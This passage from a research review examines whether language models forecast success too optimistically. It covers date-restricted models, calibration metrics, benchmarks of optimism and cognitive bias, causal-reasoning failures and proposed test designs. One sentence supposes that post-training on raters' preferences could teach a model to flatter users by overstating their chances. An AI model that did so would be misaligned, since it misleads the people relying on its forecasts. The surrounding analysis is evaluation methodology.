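TypewriterLM is also much less capable than modern models. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose sensible endings for everyday situations, it scored 36%, compared with 66% for the smaller Qwen3-4B. Some of the difference comes from the test's modern language. When the researchers selected questions on timeless topics and rewrote them in older prose, TypewriterLM scored 40% and Qwen3-4B 54%. A poor forecast from TypewriterLM could therefore come from limited ability, unfamiliar language or a lack of hindsight.

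### When memory does not improve forecasts

Arunkumar and colleagues used date-restricted models to study whether memory helps in economic forecasting. They first gave models only a date and asked whether US economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They scored the answers by ROC-AUC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

Models that could not have read the outcomes still scored up to 0.64. This can happen if a model tends to answer "above" for some dates and "below" for others, and that pattern happens to match periods of strong and weak growth. An audit that treated every score above 0.5 as evidence of memory would have wrongly attributed hindsight to some of these models.

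Seven modern models scored between 0.66 and 0.83. Six did significantly better than a set of ChronoGPT models, each asked only about years after its own cutoff. This is good evidence that the modern models remembered which years had strong growth, but there was too little data to tell whether they remembered individual quarters.

The researchers then had the models read statements and meeting minutes from the US Federal Reserve, and added the models' readings to a statistical forecast of current growth. They made 150 forecasts covering 50 quarters from 2012 to 2024. Using models whose training text could have included the outcomes, instead of date-restricted models, changed the forecast error by between a 0.9% increase and a 3.4% reduction. None of these differences was statistically significant.

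Memory may still have had an effect. The comparison could reliably detect only reductions of about 9% to 13% or more, so it would probably have missed a benefit of 3%. The basic forecast also did no better than predicting the average of past growth. Yan and colleagues had more than 61,000 headlines, which let them detect much smaller effects.

Memory could also affect the two tasks differently. A model that remembers a share price can use it directly when it judges a headline. Arunkumar and colleagues asked their models about topics such as inflation risk and then passed the answers to a separate formula, so a memory of growth might not have affected the final number. Detecting a memory shows that a model could use hindsight, but measuring how much this changes its forecasts requires a large enough forecasting test.

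### What an early cutoff leaves in

Restricting training text by date removes later outcomes, but it doesn't undo the selection that determined which earlier text survived. About 98% of TypewriterLM's training text comes from books in Harvard Library's collections. For an inventor's failed project to appear in those books, someone had to write about it, a publisher had to print the book, and the library had to keep it.

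Earlier text also contains hindsight. A historian writing about railways in 1900 knew which companies had survived the crashes of the nineteenth century. A 1913 cutoff prevents a model from learning about the First World War, but the model can still learn about the 1840s from accounts by people who knew what happened in the 1850s.

A model trained on the press that ignores strategy would overestimate the chances of firms that opened after its cutoff just as much. Its training text wouldn't include their outcomes, but it might still give each firm a 77% chance of success when the true rate was 10%. Likewise, testing investment strategies only with date-limited models would not restore delisted shares to the data.

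## Measuring whether forecasts lean towards success

A model that has learned too high a base rate of success will give forecasts that are too high on average. The model's tilt is its average forecast for a complete set of attempts minus the actual success rate. If its forecasts average 60% but only 40% of the attempts succeed, the tilt is +20 percentage points.

Forecasts can have zero tilt and still be poor, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers therefore also measure the slope of results on forecasts, which is how many points the success rate rises for each extra point of forecast. The slope should be 1. A lower slope means that the forecasts vary more from case to case than the actual success rates do. Tilt and slope both concern calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. ROC-AUC measures a separate skill called discrimination,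 the ability to rank cases by how likely they are to succeed.

Suppose that 60 of 100 promising projects succeed, along with 20 of 100 unpromising ones. The table compares four forecasters.

| Forecaster | Promising | Unpromising | Tilt | Slope | ROC-AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 60% | 20% | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Optimistic | 80% | 40% | +20 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Exaggerating | 80% | 0% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
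| Undiscriminating | 40% | 40% | 0 | none | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The three flawed forecasters have the same Brier score, but only the optimistic one leans towards success. It also ranks projects as well as the accurate forecaster does.

The slope has a different meaning if a researcher calculates it the other way round, as the change in forecasts for each change in results. The accurate forecaster gave an average of 50% to the projects that succeeded and 33% to those that failed, so its slope in this direction is 0.17. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster has a slope below 1 in this direction unless it gives every success 100% and every failure 0%.

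### Forecasting the size of an effect

The same measures apply when the result is a number, such as how much a training scheme raises wages. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the public plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked them to predict the effects without web access. The main sample contains 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026.

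Each model made forecasts only for papers released after its stated knowledge cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, this left 862 questions from 21 papers released since May. Vivalt expressed effects in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome normally varies. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations is one point.

Astra's squared error averaged 0.021, compared with 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers and 0.040 for always predicting zero. GPT-5.1, an older model, scored 0.030 on the same questions. Part of the error is unavoidable, because a study's reported effect depends partly on which people happened to take part. Vivalt estimated and subtracted this part for the 538 questions with the necessary figures, which left an error of 0.015 for Astra and 0.038 for always predicting zero.

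If most treatments did nothing, a model that predicted success for every treatment would do worse than one that always predicted zero, so Astra's result rules out extreme optimism but not milder optimism. If every treatment in a set had an effect of 0.2, a model that always forecast 0.3 would exaggerate every effect by half, yet its squared error would be 0.01, compared with 0.04 for predicting zero.

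Vivalt also fitted lines to the forecasts and results, with slopes of 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.90 for Claude Fable 5 and 0.86 for Astra. The lines supplement a chart that groups questions by the size of the forecast, so they probably describe how results change with forecasts. If so, when Astra forecast an effect 0.10 larger, the reported effect was about 0.086 larger, so Astra slightly exaggerated the difference. If the lines instead describe how forecasts change with results, the slopes would not show exaggeration.

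On either reading, the slopes do not measure whether forecasts lean towards success, because they would stay the same if a model added 0.1 to every forecast. Some outcomes, such as debt or school absences, are bad when they rise, so a high forecast is not always optimistic. To measure the lean, a researcher has to reverse the sign of those outcomes and then subtract the average result from the average forecast. Vivalt reversed them for a chart of all the forecasts and results, few of which were negative. But the main accuracy figures, absolute and squared error, count a forecast that is too high the same as one that is too low by the same amount.

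The models also gave a range for each effect, which should contain the reported result 80% of the time. The ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time for five of the six models, and 65% of the time for GPT-5.1. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so the models had some ability to identify the questions they would get wrong. Ranges can contain the right share of results and still lean towards success if most of the results outside them are worse than the model expected.

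### Results that nobody released

Vivalt's test could include only studies with released results. The plans of 39 papers yielded 14,103 questions, but Vivalt could match only 5,307 to a result. Further checks, including whether the result could be expressed in standard deviations and whether it answered the question closely enough, reduced these to the final 1,459.

Many questions dropped out for technical reasons unrelated to success. But researchers may also have left out some outcomes because they found no effect, and studies that never led to a paper are missing. As with the unreported clinical trials, a model's forecasts could show no lean towards success on the released results and still be too optimistic across everything the researchers measured.

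Vivalt suggests that selective reporting may be a smaller problem here because most of the studies are randomised trials. However, the TESS experiments were also randomised trials, and most of their null results were never published.

The models could also have had hints about the results, because some study plans included findings from a small pilot. The plan for a study of discrimination in nursing-home admissions, for example, included pilot results showing racial differences of 11 to 20 percentage points. Vivalt repeated the analysis without papers whose plans contained pilot findings, hypothetical results or main-study statistics that had to be deleted before the test. Astra still did better than always predicting zero, with an error of 0.025 against 0.049.

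No model reported recalling a result from the 39 papers, although models did recall results from papers that Vivalt had excluded because some findings were already public. This is some evidence against lookahead bias. Every model also still did better than the average effect in the remaining papers after up to half of the papers were removed, starting with those it had forecast most accurately.

### Asking a model to play the participants

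Researchers can also predict an experiment's results by having a language model answer as each participant might. They show a message to some simulated participants and nothing to others, then compare the two groups' answers. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Ashokkumar and colleagues applied this method to 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They used GPT-4, now a very old model.

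The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as pooled forecasts from people. The correlation stayed high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended. It was lower in a second collection of 15 very large studies, though still comparable to that of pooled expert forecasts. But the predictions consistently overestimated the size of the effects.

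A correlation can't detect overestimated effects, because doubling every forecast leaves it unchanged. Overestimating effects is also different from optimism. If a message reduces support for a policy by 2 points and a model predicts a fall of 5, the forecast is exaggerated but not optimistic. It leans towards success only if success means, as it often does for researchers and journals, finding a clear effect in the direction the researchers predicted.

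GPT-4 might have learned from journals to predict large effects, since published effects are often exaggerated. Simulating people could also make its predictions too large. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) studied an experiment in which 59,508 people from 62 countries saw either one of 11 messages about climate change or no message. They had three small, older models answer as each person and compared the models' answers with the real ones.

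Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action among real people (0.11), but more strongly among the people GPT-4o-mini simulated (0.39). The simulated correlation rose to 0.75 when the prompt asked the model to reason from a theory linking values, beliefs and behaviour. A simulated person who becomes more concerned may therefore be too likely to act on that concern. This could exaggerate a message's effect on behaviour even if success stories had no influence on the forecast. It is only part of the explanation, because telling the model that behaviour changes less than attitudes did not reliably improve its forecasts.

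Li and Ji mainly criticize researchers for trusting simulated experiments because the simulated answers look realistic. If people's average support for a policy is 50 without a message and 52 with it, a simulation that gives 40 and 42 is wrong by 10 points both times but gets the 2-point effect right. A simulation that gives 49 and 55 looks more realistic but triples the effect to 6 points.

The three models matched individual answers almost as well as simple statistical formulas fitted to the human data, with average errors of 24 to 26 points, compared with 23 to 24 for the formulas. The models' errors on the effects were about twice as large as the formulas' errors, at 8.7 to 9.4 points compared with 4.3 to 4.4. Across countries, the correlation between errors on individual answers and errors on the effects was only 0.10.

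Giving the models examples from similar people produced the most realistic answers but worsened most of the effect estimates. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

This objection does not undermine the correlations Ashokkumar and colleagues found, because they compared predicted effects directly with real ones. It applies when there is no real experiment to compare with, which is when people would most like to use a simulation.

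### When forecasts are too low

Language models don't always overestimate the chance of success. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduced EDB-Bio, a set of about 100,000 biological hypotheses with known answers. A typical hypothesis is that a certain drug increases the activity of a certain gene in one cancer cell line. The model reads up to 16 results from related experiments and gives the probability that the hypothesis is true.

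The table gives averages over three areas of biology: drug effects on genes, the genes cancer cells need to grow, and links between genetic variants and human traits. Calibration error is the average gap between the probability stated for a set of hypotheses and the share of them that were true. Ibis0 is a version of the Qwen3 model that Igoe and colleagues trained for this task.

| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | ROC-AUC |
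|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3, answering at once | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.66 |
| Ibis0, answering at once | 0.193 | 0.032 | 0.77 |
| Ibis0, with a numerical output | 0.177 | 0.066 | 0.82 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ranked hypotheses much better than chance, but their Brier scores were worse than the score for always saying 50% because they were poorly calibrated. Their probabilities were generally too low, so their forecasts leaned away from success.

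The way Igoe and colleagues selected the test cases probably explains much of this. They made half the hypotheses in each area true, but in the original data only about 9% of the drug measurements and 10% of the cancer-gene measurements are positive. A model that had learned how rare positive results are, and did not know about the selection, would give probabilities that were right for the original data but too low for the test.

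The odds formula for selected records roughly estimates the size of this effect. A rate of 9% means odds of about 1 to 10, and balancing the set multiplies them by 10, to 1 to 1. Suppose the evidence justifies a probability of 80% in the balanced set, or odds of 4 to 1. A model that interprets the evidence correctly but starts from the natural rate would give odds of 4 to 10, or 29%. Its ranking of the hypotheses would not change, because the same multiplier applies to all of them.

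The differences between the three areas fit this explanation. Records of genetic links come from a catalogue of published findings that contains few negative results, so there is less reason to forecast a low success rate for them. Claude Opus 5's calibration error was 0.08 for genetic links, compared with 0.33 for drug effects and 0.31 for cancer genes. GPT-5.6 Sol's was also lowest for genetic links, at 0.18.

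Other evidence suggests that the balance is not the whole explanation. When Igoe and colleagues told the models to start from a probability of 50%, calibration improved only modestly and the ranking got worse. The models may have been unable to follow the instruction properly or made other mistakes. The natural rates are also only a rough guide, because Igoe and colleagues left out genes that almost all or almost no cancer cells need.

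EDB-Bio therefore doesn't support the idea that models expect too many successes. It doesn't show that they are too pessimistic about real experiments either, since that would require a test on hypotheses that succeed at their natural rate. The models also had unusually complete evidence. In the drug cases, 88% of the results they read were inconclusive, while someone who reads only journals would see far fewer null results.

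### What training on a scoring rule changed

Igoe and colleagues trained Ibis0 with a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probability. The Brier score has this property. If an event has a true chance q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term on the right doesn't depend on the forecast, so the score is lowest when p equals q. Overstating the chance of success by 20 percentage points raises the score by the same amount as understating it by 20.

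In one version of the training, Qwen3 stated a probability for each hypothesis and received a reward of 1 minus the squared error. This reduced its calibration error from 0.310 to 0.032 and improved its ranking. Another version replaced the model's usual text output with a single number and had the best Brier score and ranking.

Training also improved how Qwen3 responded to new evidence. Igoe and colleagues measured this with a slope. A slope of 1 means that the outcomes justify the changes in the model's forecasts, and a lower slope means that the changes are too large. When the untrained model answered immediately, its slope was 0.13, so its changes were about eight times too large. After training, the slope was 0.89. The version with a numerical output made the best forecasts overall, but its slope was only 0.41.

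To test whether the training helped in other subjects, Igoe and colleagues trained the numerical version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. The good calibration carried over, but the improved ranking did not. They point out that calibration may have carried over because half the hypotheses in each area were true, so the model might have learned that rate rather than how to judge uncertainty in general.

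Outside the test, a 50% forecast from Ibis0 for a drug hypothesis would correspond to a probability of about 9% at the natural rate. Training on a balanced set could thus make a model overestimate the chance of success in the laboratory, even though its forecasts in the test were well calibrated.

### A score that ignores direction

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure optimism without waiting for results. They wrote 60 short scenarios about matters such as exams, small businesses and exercise routines. For each one, they asked a model for the probability of success and, separately, for the probability of failure. They then calculated

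score = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)) = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average score is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Of the 16 models they tested, 14 were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 to +16.6. The other two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were pessimistic, at −5.1 and −7.7.

But the score doesn't change if the two answers are swapped, so it can't measure a preference for success over failure. A model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure scores −15, which counts as pessimistic, while a model that gives it a 30% chance of success and a 90% chance of failure scores +20, which counts as optimistic. In one of Cho and Koshiyama's examples, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing, which they describe as pessimistic.

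They also published the two parts of the score for six models, from a smaller run of the test. The last column below is the average probability of success minus the average probability of failure.

| Model | P(success) | P(failure) | Score | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
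| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

Three of the five models with positive scores gave failure a higher probability than success on average. Gemini Pro 3.1 is labelled "optimistic" but leaned further towards failure than Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model in the table labelled "pessimistic". Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's high score comes from inflating both probabilities, not from directional optimism.

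Subtracting the two probabilities gives the direction of the difference but can't show which model is biased. The scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to check whether 48% is too low or too high.

A positive score shows that a model tends to give a high probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. This affects other tests because researchers usually ask only about success. On these scenarios, GPT-5.4-mini gives success an average probability of 57% when asked about success, but its answers about failure imply a probability of only 44%. A researcher who asked only about success could mistake this sensitivity to wording for a lean towards success. Asking both questions and averaging the two probabilities of success gives about 51%.

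The tendency disappeared when a scenario stated the relevant probability, such as an acceptance rate of 25%. It also depended on the task. Cho and Koshiyama asked seven models how strongly they recommended taking an action and how strongly they recommended not taking it, and six had negative scores. The formula is the same, so a negative score means only that the two recommendations added up to less than 100, although Cho and Koshiyama call it caution.

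### Whether a tilt comes from the corpus

A chatbot's forecasts depend on its post-training as well as its pretraining text, so either could make it predict success too often. For example, people who rate a model's answers may prefer encouraging ones, which could teach it to overstate a user's chances even if its pretraining text included every failure. Post-training could also hide a bias towards success that came from the pretraining text.

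Cho and Koshiyama provide the most direct evidence that post-training matters. They compared 11 base models, which have only been pretrained, with the chat versions developers made from them. The two models in each pair share the same design and pretraining text, so the difference in their scores should come mainly from post-training.

| Family | Pairs | Change in score after post-training |
|---|---|---|
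| Qwen | 5 | −5.6 to −16.2 |
| Llama | 4 | +15.2 to +40.9 |
| Gemma | 1 | +53.5 |
| Mistral | 1 | −2.8 |

The changes are large and consistent within the two families that have several pairs. They show that post-training can greatly change a model's stated probabilities while its corpus stays the same. But Cho and Koshiyama report only the combined score for these models, so Llama's increases could come from higher probabilities of success, higher probabilities of failure, or both. The increases therefore do not show that post-training made Llama optimistic.

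Some of the comparisons are also unreliable because base models have learned to continue text, not to follow instructions. The Mistral base model gave a readable answer only 11% of the time, and the two largest Llama base models about 60% of the time. The answers that Cho and Koshiyama could read may not be representative.

Ibis0 is another example, and the direction of the change is clearer. Igoe and colleagues raised Qwen3's average forecast towards 50% without changing its pretraining text. A researcher who tested only the finished model could not separate the effect of the corpus from that of the later training.

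Testing both the base and chat versions of a model on real cases with known outcomes would help show whether excess optimism comes from the corpus or from post-training. If the base model's forecasts average 15 points above the actual success rate and the chat model's are accurate, post-training has concealed the base model's optimism. If only the chat model is too optimistic, the corpus is an unlikely cause. To avoid unreadable answers, the researcher could end each case with a sentence such as "The trial met its main goal:" and compare the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the next word.

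If the base model's forecasts lean towards success, that would not prove that survivorship bias is the cause. The model might give "yes" a high probability because that word is more common after a colon, whatever the topic. The researcher could test for this by reversing the sentence so that "yes" means the trial failed. The researcher could also compare topics, as Lee proposed for clinical trials, to see whether the lean is largest where the written record leaves out the most failures.

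## Testing whether a model takes sequence and success for cause

A model can correctly predict what share of attempts succeed and still be wrong about why they succeed. One way to test for this error is to edit a story and check whether the model's answer changes when it should.

Suppose a bakery repaints its front. A week later an office opens next door, its staff start buying lunch at the bakery, and sales double. Nothing in this story suggests that the paint doubled the sales. A model should reach the same conclusion if the story starts with the sales figures and works backwards, if the bakery goes bankrupt a year later, or if the shop sells seaweed instead of bread. Its conclusion should change if the new customers are passers-by who noticed the paint, even though only a few words are different.

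A researcher needs both kinds of edit because only a model that follows the causes will give the same answer to all the retellings and change it for the new customers. A model that denies every causal claim would pass the first test, and a model that reacts to any change in wording would pass the second.

### The order of events and the order of words

The post hoc fallacy is inferring that one event caused another because it came first. Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, tested for it with invented events, so the models could not have already read about the causes. They drew a hidden diagram of which of 100 numbered events caused which, and generated 40,000 short texts consistent with it. In the main experiment, these texts described only which events happened before which others.

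The researchers further trained Llama 2 models on these texts. For pairs of events, they then compared the probabilities each model gave to the claims that X causes Y, that Y causes X, and that there is no causal relation. Random choice would select each claim a third of the time.

The version with 7 billion parameters had learned the order of the words rather than the order of the events. When every training sentence had the form "X preceded Y", the model inferred that X causes Y in 93% of cases if the test also named X first, but in only 2% if the test named Y first, as in "Y is caused by X". When every training sentence had the form "Y followed X", the figures were 0% and 100%. Models with 13 and 70 billion parameters had the same problem. Rewriting a tenth of the sentences to name the events in the opposite order reduced it.

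Ordinary text may encourage a model to treat whichever term is mentioned first as the cause. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for 40 well-known causal relations, such as smoking and cancer. When the two terms appeared close together, the cause came first 61% of the time.

When the training sentences named the events in random order, the models learned something about time. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly inferred that the later event had not caused the earlier one in 77% of cases, against 50% for guessing. But models of all three sizes also inferred more often than chance that the earlier event had caused the later one, and this was more frequent in the larger models. When the test had only two options, that X causes Y or that it does not, the smallest model chose "causes" 71% of the time.

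Another set of texts described what would have happened otherwise, for example that Y would not have occurred without X. Such statements support a causal conclusion, but the same model drew it only 55% of the time in the two-option test, barely better than guessing. The model inferred causes more readily from sequence than from this better evidence. This is a problem for a model that learns from success stories, which usually describe what the founder did before succeeding and rarely what would have happened if the founder had done something else.

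The experiment measured the fallacy only on pairs of events that were real causes and effects in the hidden diagram, so the models' "errors" were true conclusions that the texts did not justify. Events from the same causal chain also tended to appear in the same texts, which may have given the models a legitimate clue that the events were linked. Pairs that happened in sequence without any causal link would have been a better test.

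Joshi and colleagues then added explicit statements to some of the texts that one event can cause another or that it does not. For pairs without such a statement, the model now chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y". This reduced the fallacy, but these pairs were also real causes and effects, so the model had become more cautious without becoming better at finding causes.

### Stories told backwards

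Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives*, tested language models on stories in everyday language. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B wrote about 2,500 stories from chains of events, with each event explicitly leading to the next. Researchers who had not seen the chains correctly reconstructed them from 100 of the stories 98% of the time, so the stories were clear. The models then answered questions about whether one event in a story had caused another.

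In one causal chain, an art exhibition leads to a wine tasting, which leads to a charity fundraiser. The reversed story begins with the fundraiser and explains that the tasting made it possible. GPT-4o did very well on stories told in causal order and worse on reversed ones, where it often mistook the first event mentioned for the cause. Its accuracy on reversed stories also tended to fall as they got longer. Giving it worked examples or telling it to reason step by step made little difference.

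This weakness could matter for retrospective narratives, because a company profile often describes the billion-dollar sale before the company's start in the founder's garage.

Familiarity had a similar effect. Yamin and colleagues wrote stories that contradict common knowledge, such as one in which a stressful job causes a lack of sleep, which makes a woman happier and sharpens her mind. They told these stories in causal order, so that reversal could not explain any mistakes. GPT-4o generally answered correctly about stories that agreed with what it had learned and poorly about those that did not. A model trained on many accounts of persistence leading to success might therefore misread a story about a firm that succeeded because it gave up on a product.

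The models did much better when the researchers asked only for a list of the story's causes in order and worked out the answers from that list themselves. GPT-4o was then as accurate on reversed stories as on the others. It also improved greatly on stories that contradicted common knowledge, and its accuracy fell less as stories got longer. But when GPT-4o received both its list and the original story and had to answer the questions itself, the improvement on reversed stories disappeared, and it gave answers that contradicted the causes it had correctly identified.

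As in *Evidence-Type Competition*, wrong answers are therefore weak evidence that a model can't work out the causes. Right answers are also limited evidence that it can, because these stories state the true causes openly, which a magazine profile may not.

Llama 2 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so neither set of results describes current models. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, which might help, although step-by-step reasoning did little for GPT-4o. The post hoc fallacy also may not keep growing with model size. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models for cognitive biases and found biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases, with larger models generally less biased. The experiment with reversed stories is easy to repeat on any chatbot because it needs only written answers, while the one with invented events requires training the model further.

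### When the figure for failures is missing

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, including survivorship bias. In each survivorship test, a manager must pick good items from a pool that also contains bad ones. For example, a manager might be choosing among suppliers, where 93% of the good ones and 92% of the bad ones have a quality certificate. One version of the question gives both figures, and the other gives only the 93%. The model rates from 1 to 7 how important the certificate is for telling good suppliers from bad ones.

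The researchers drew both percentages at random from between 90% and 95%, so the trait was always nearly useless. They calculated

score = (rating with one figure − rating with both figures) ÷ the larger rating

A model that gives a rating of 6 when given one figure and 2 when given both would score (6 − 2) ÷ 6 = 0.67. Each model took 1,000 tests, based on 200 business scenarios. The average score was 0.43. The published average of 0.41 seems to include a baseline that answered at random. The table compares smaller and larger models from the same families.

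| Family | Smaller model | Score | Larger model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 0.30 | GPT-4o | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B | 0.39 | 405B | 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 | 9B | 0.34 | 27B | 0.72 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Flash | 0.52 | Pro | 0.72 |
| Mistral | Small | 0.72 | Large | 0.64 |
| WizardLM-2 | 7B | 0.16 | 8x22B | 0.06 |

Larger models appear more biased in four of the six families, but this may be because a model can also get a low score by using the data poorly. On a scale from 1 to 7, the highest possible score is 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86, for a model that rates the trait 7 when given one figure and 1 when given both. Llama 3.1 405B could average 0.82 only by rating the trait close to 1 almost every time it was given both figures, which is the right answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, scored −0.01. A model that accounted for the missing figure and did not rate the trait highly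 would score near zero, but so would one that failed to take the bad suppliers into account even when given the figure for them.

The score also gives more weight to a small change at the bottom of the scale than to the same change at the top. Moving from 1 to 2 scores 0.5, while moving from 6 to 7 scores 0.14.

A higher rating can also be reasonable when the second figure is missing. Someone who knows only that 93% of good suppliers have the certificate can't tell whether the share among bad suppliers is 92% or 10%. If every share seems equally likely, the best guess is 50%, and a certificate held by 93% of good suppliers and 50% of bad ones would be quite useful. Ideally, a model would point out that the figure is missing, but the prompt required the models to select exactly one rating.

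The two versions of the question test different abilities. A model given both figures only has to compare them, but a model given one has to notice, without a hint, that the other is missing. A model might accurately explain the story of Wald's bombers because its training text contains many versions of it, yet still recommend the certificate. Fettach and De Bie's instructions for finding hindsight in news articles also test recognition, since they define the fault and tell the model to look for it.

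A better test for survivorship bias would let the model answer in its own words. The researcher could give only the 93% figure, ask how the manager should choose a supplier, and count how often the model's answers mention the bad suppliers. Asking what else the manager should find out would make the test easier for the model, because the question hints that something is missing. In some tests, the hidden share of bad suppliers with the certificate should be 30% instead of 92%. The researcher could then reveal that figure and check that the model starts to recommend the certificate. Without this check, a model that dismissed every trait would look unbiased.

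### Judging a decision by its result

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision maker knew at the time. It would make survivorship bias worse, because a model with outcome bias that was trained mostly on accounts of successes would rate nearly every decision in its training text as wise.

The psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published a well-known test in 1988. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a collection of answers from more than 2,000 people, includes one of its questions. A 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition that has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but some patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Some people read that the operation succeeded, and others read that the patient died. Both groups rated the doctor's decision from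 −3 (very bad) to 3 (excellent).

The average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. In a later round, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. In the dataset's wording of the question, the risk of dying is 8% in the version that ends in success and 2% in the version that ends in death, so people gave the lower rating to the safer decision.

Direct tests of outcome bias in language models are hard to find, but two papers describe related faults. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) examines models that grade other models' answers. Its list of biases includes "fallacy oversight", in which a grader overlooks errors in the reasoning because the final result is correct. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) had a language model assess the same business model with and without a line saying that Peter Thiel, Elon Musk or an unknown person backed it.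 The famous names shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

In a test for outcome bias, chance has to decide whether the person in the story succeeds. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) studies how models explain results. It uses pairs of stories that differ only in whether someone succeeds, such as a player who scores the winning goal and one who misses it. But a miss is evidence about the player's skill, so a model could reasonably judge the two players differently without being biased by the outcome.

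Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models more directly for hindsight. They asked the models to assess an estimate by evaluators who did not know the true value. One version of the prompt revealed that value, and every model shifted its answers towards it on average, with scores from 0.12 to 0.53.

*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) applies a more careful design to newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A model first estimates the chance of each of two possible outcomes in 90 everyday situations. In separate conversations, the prompt states that one of the outcomes happened and asks the model to reconstruct its prediction from the situation alone. Hindsight is measured as the average rise in the estimates. Some prompts also tell the model to set the outcome aside, to test whether that instruction helps.

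Jhang mainly tested whether models give less biased answers when they state five weighted estimates instead of one. Across this bias and four others, only one of 45 planned comparisons showed an effect larger than the minimum Jhang had set in advance as worth attention, and that effect was harmful. With five estimates, gpt-oss-120b became less certain that an outcome had happened, even though the prompt had just said so. The answer format can evidently change the result, so it should be the same in every version of a test.

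### A matched pair of firms

A test for outcome bias in business stories could use pairs like this invented one. An ice-cream maker has £2 million in the bank and can spend £1 million to double its production before the summer. If the summer is warm, the firm will recover the money and make a £1.5 million profit. If the summer is cool, it will lose the £1 million. Sixty of the last 100 summers were warm, and no forecast is available. The chief executive, who never lets a meeting run longer than ten minutes, decides to go ahead.

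In one version the summer is warm and the firm makes its profit, and in the other it is cool and the firm loses money. The decision was reasonable in both because its expected gain was 0.6 × £1.5 million − 0.4 × £1 million = £0.5 million. The researcher asks three questions about each version, each in a new conversation so that the model can't compare its answers.

| Question | Good answer | Sign of a problem |
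|---|---|---|
| How good was the decision, from −3 to 3? | The same rating for both firms | A higher rating after the warm summer (outcome bias) |
| Before the summer, how likely was the investment to pay off? | 60% for both firms | More than 60% after the warm summer and less after the cool one (hindsight) |
| Did the short meetings affect the result? | Nothing in the story suggests it | They helped the firm that succeeded and hurt the one that failed (success taken for cause) |

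The third question comes closest to what a reader of success stories does. Every successful founder has habits, and a writer who already knows that the founder succeeded can present any of them as the reason for the success.

The story has to state the odds, because otherwise the result would be evidence of how good the decision was. Suppose half of all investments like the firm's are good bets, which pay off 60% of the time, and half are bad bets, which pay off 30% of the time. After a success, the chance that the firm made a good bet is 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.3) = 67%. After a failure, it is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.7) = 36%. A model that wasn't given the odds would therefore be right to rate the successful firm's decision higher.

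The researcher also needs versions that change the facts but keep the same ending. If only 20 of the last 100 summers were warm, the investment has an expected loss of £0.5 million, and the rating should fall even if the firm gets lucky. A model that gives every decision a 2 would pass the comparison of endings but fail this one. For the question about meetings, the researcher could add that the short meeting let the firm claim a supplier's discount before it expired. The meetings then helped both firms, including the one that lost money.

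The number of pairs depends on the size of the bias the researcher wants to detect. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual threshold for statistical significance,

number of pairs = 7.84 × (s ÷ d)²

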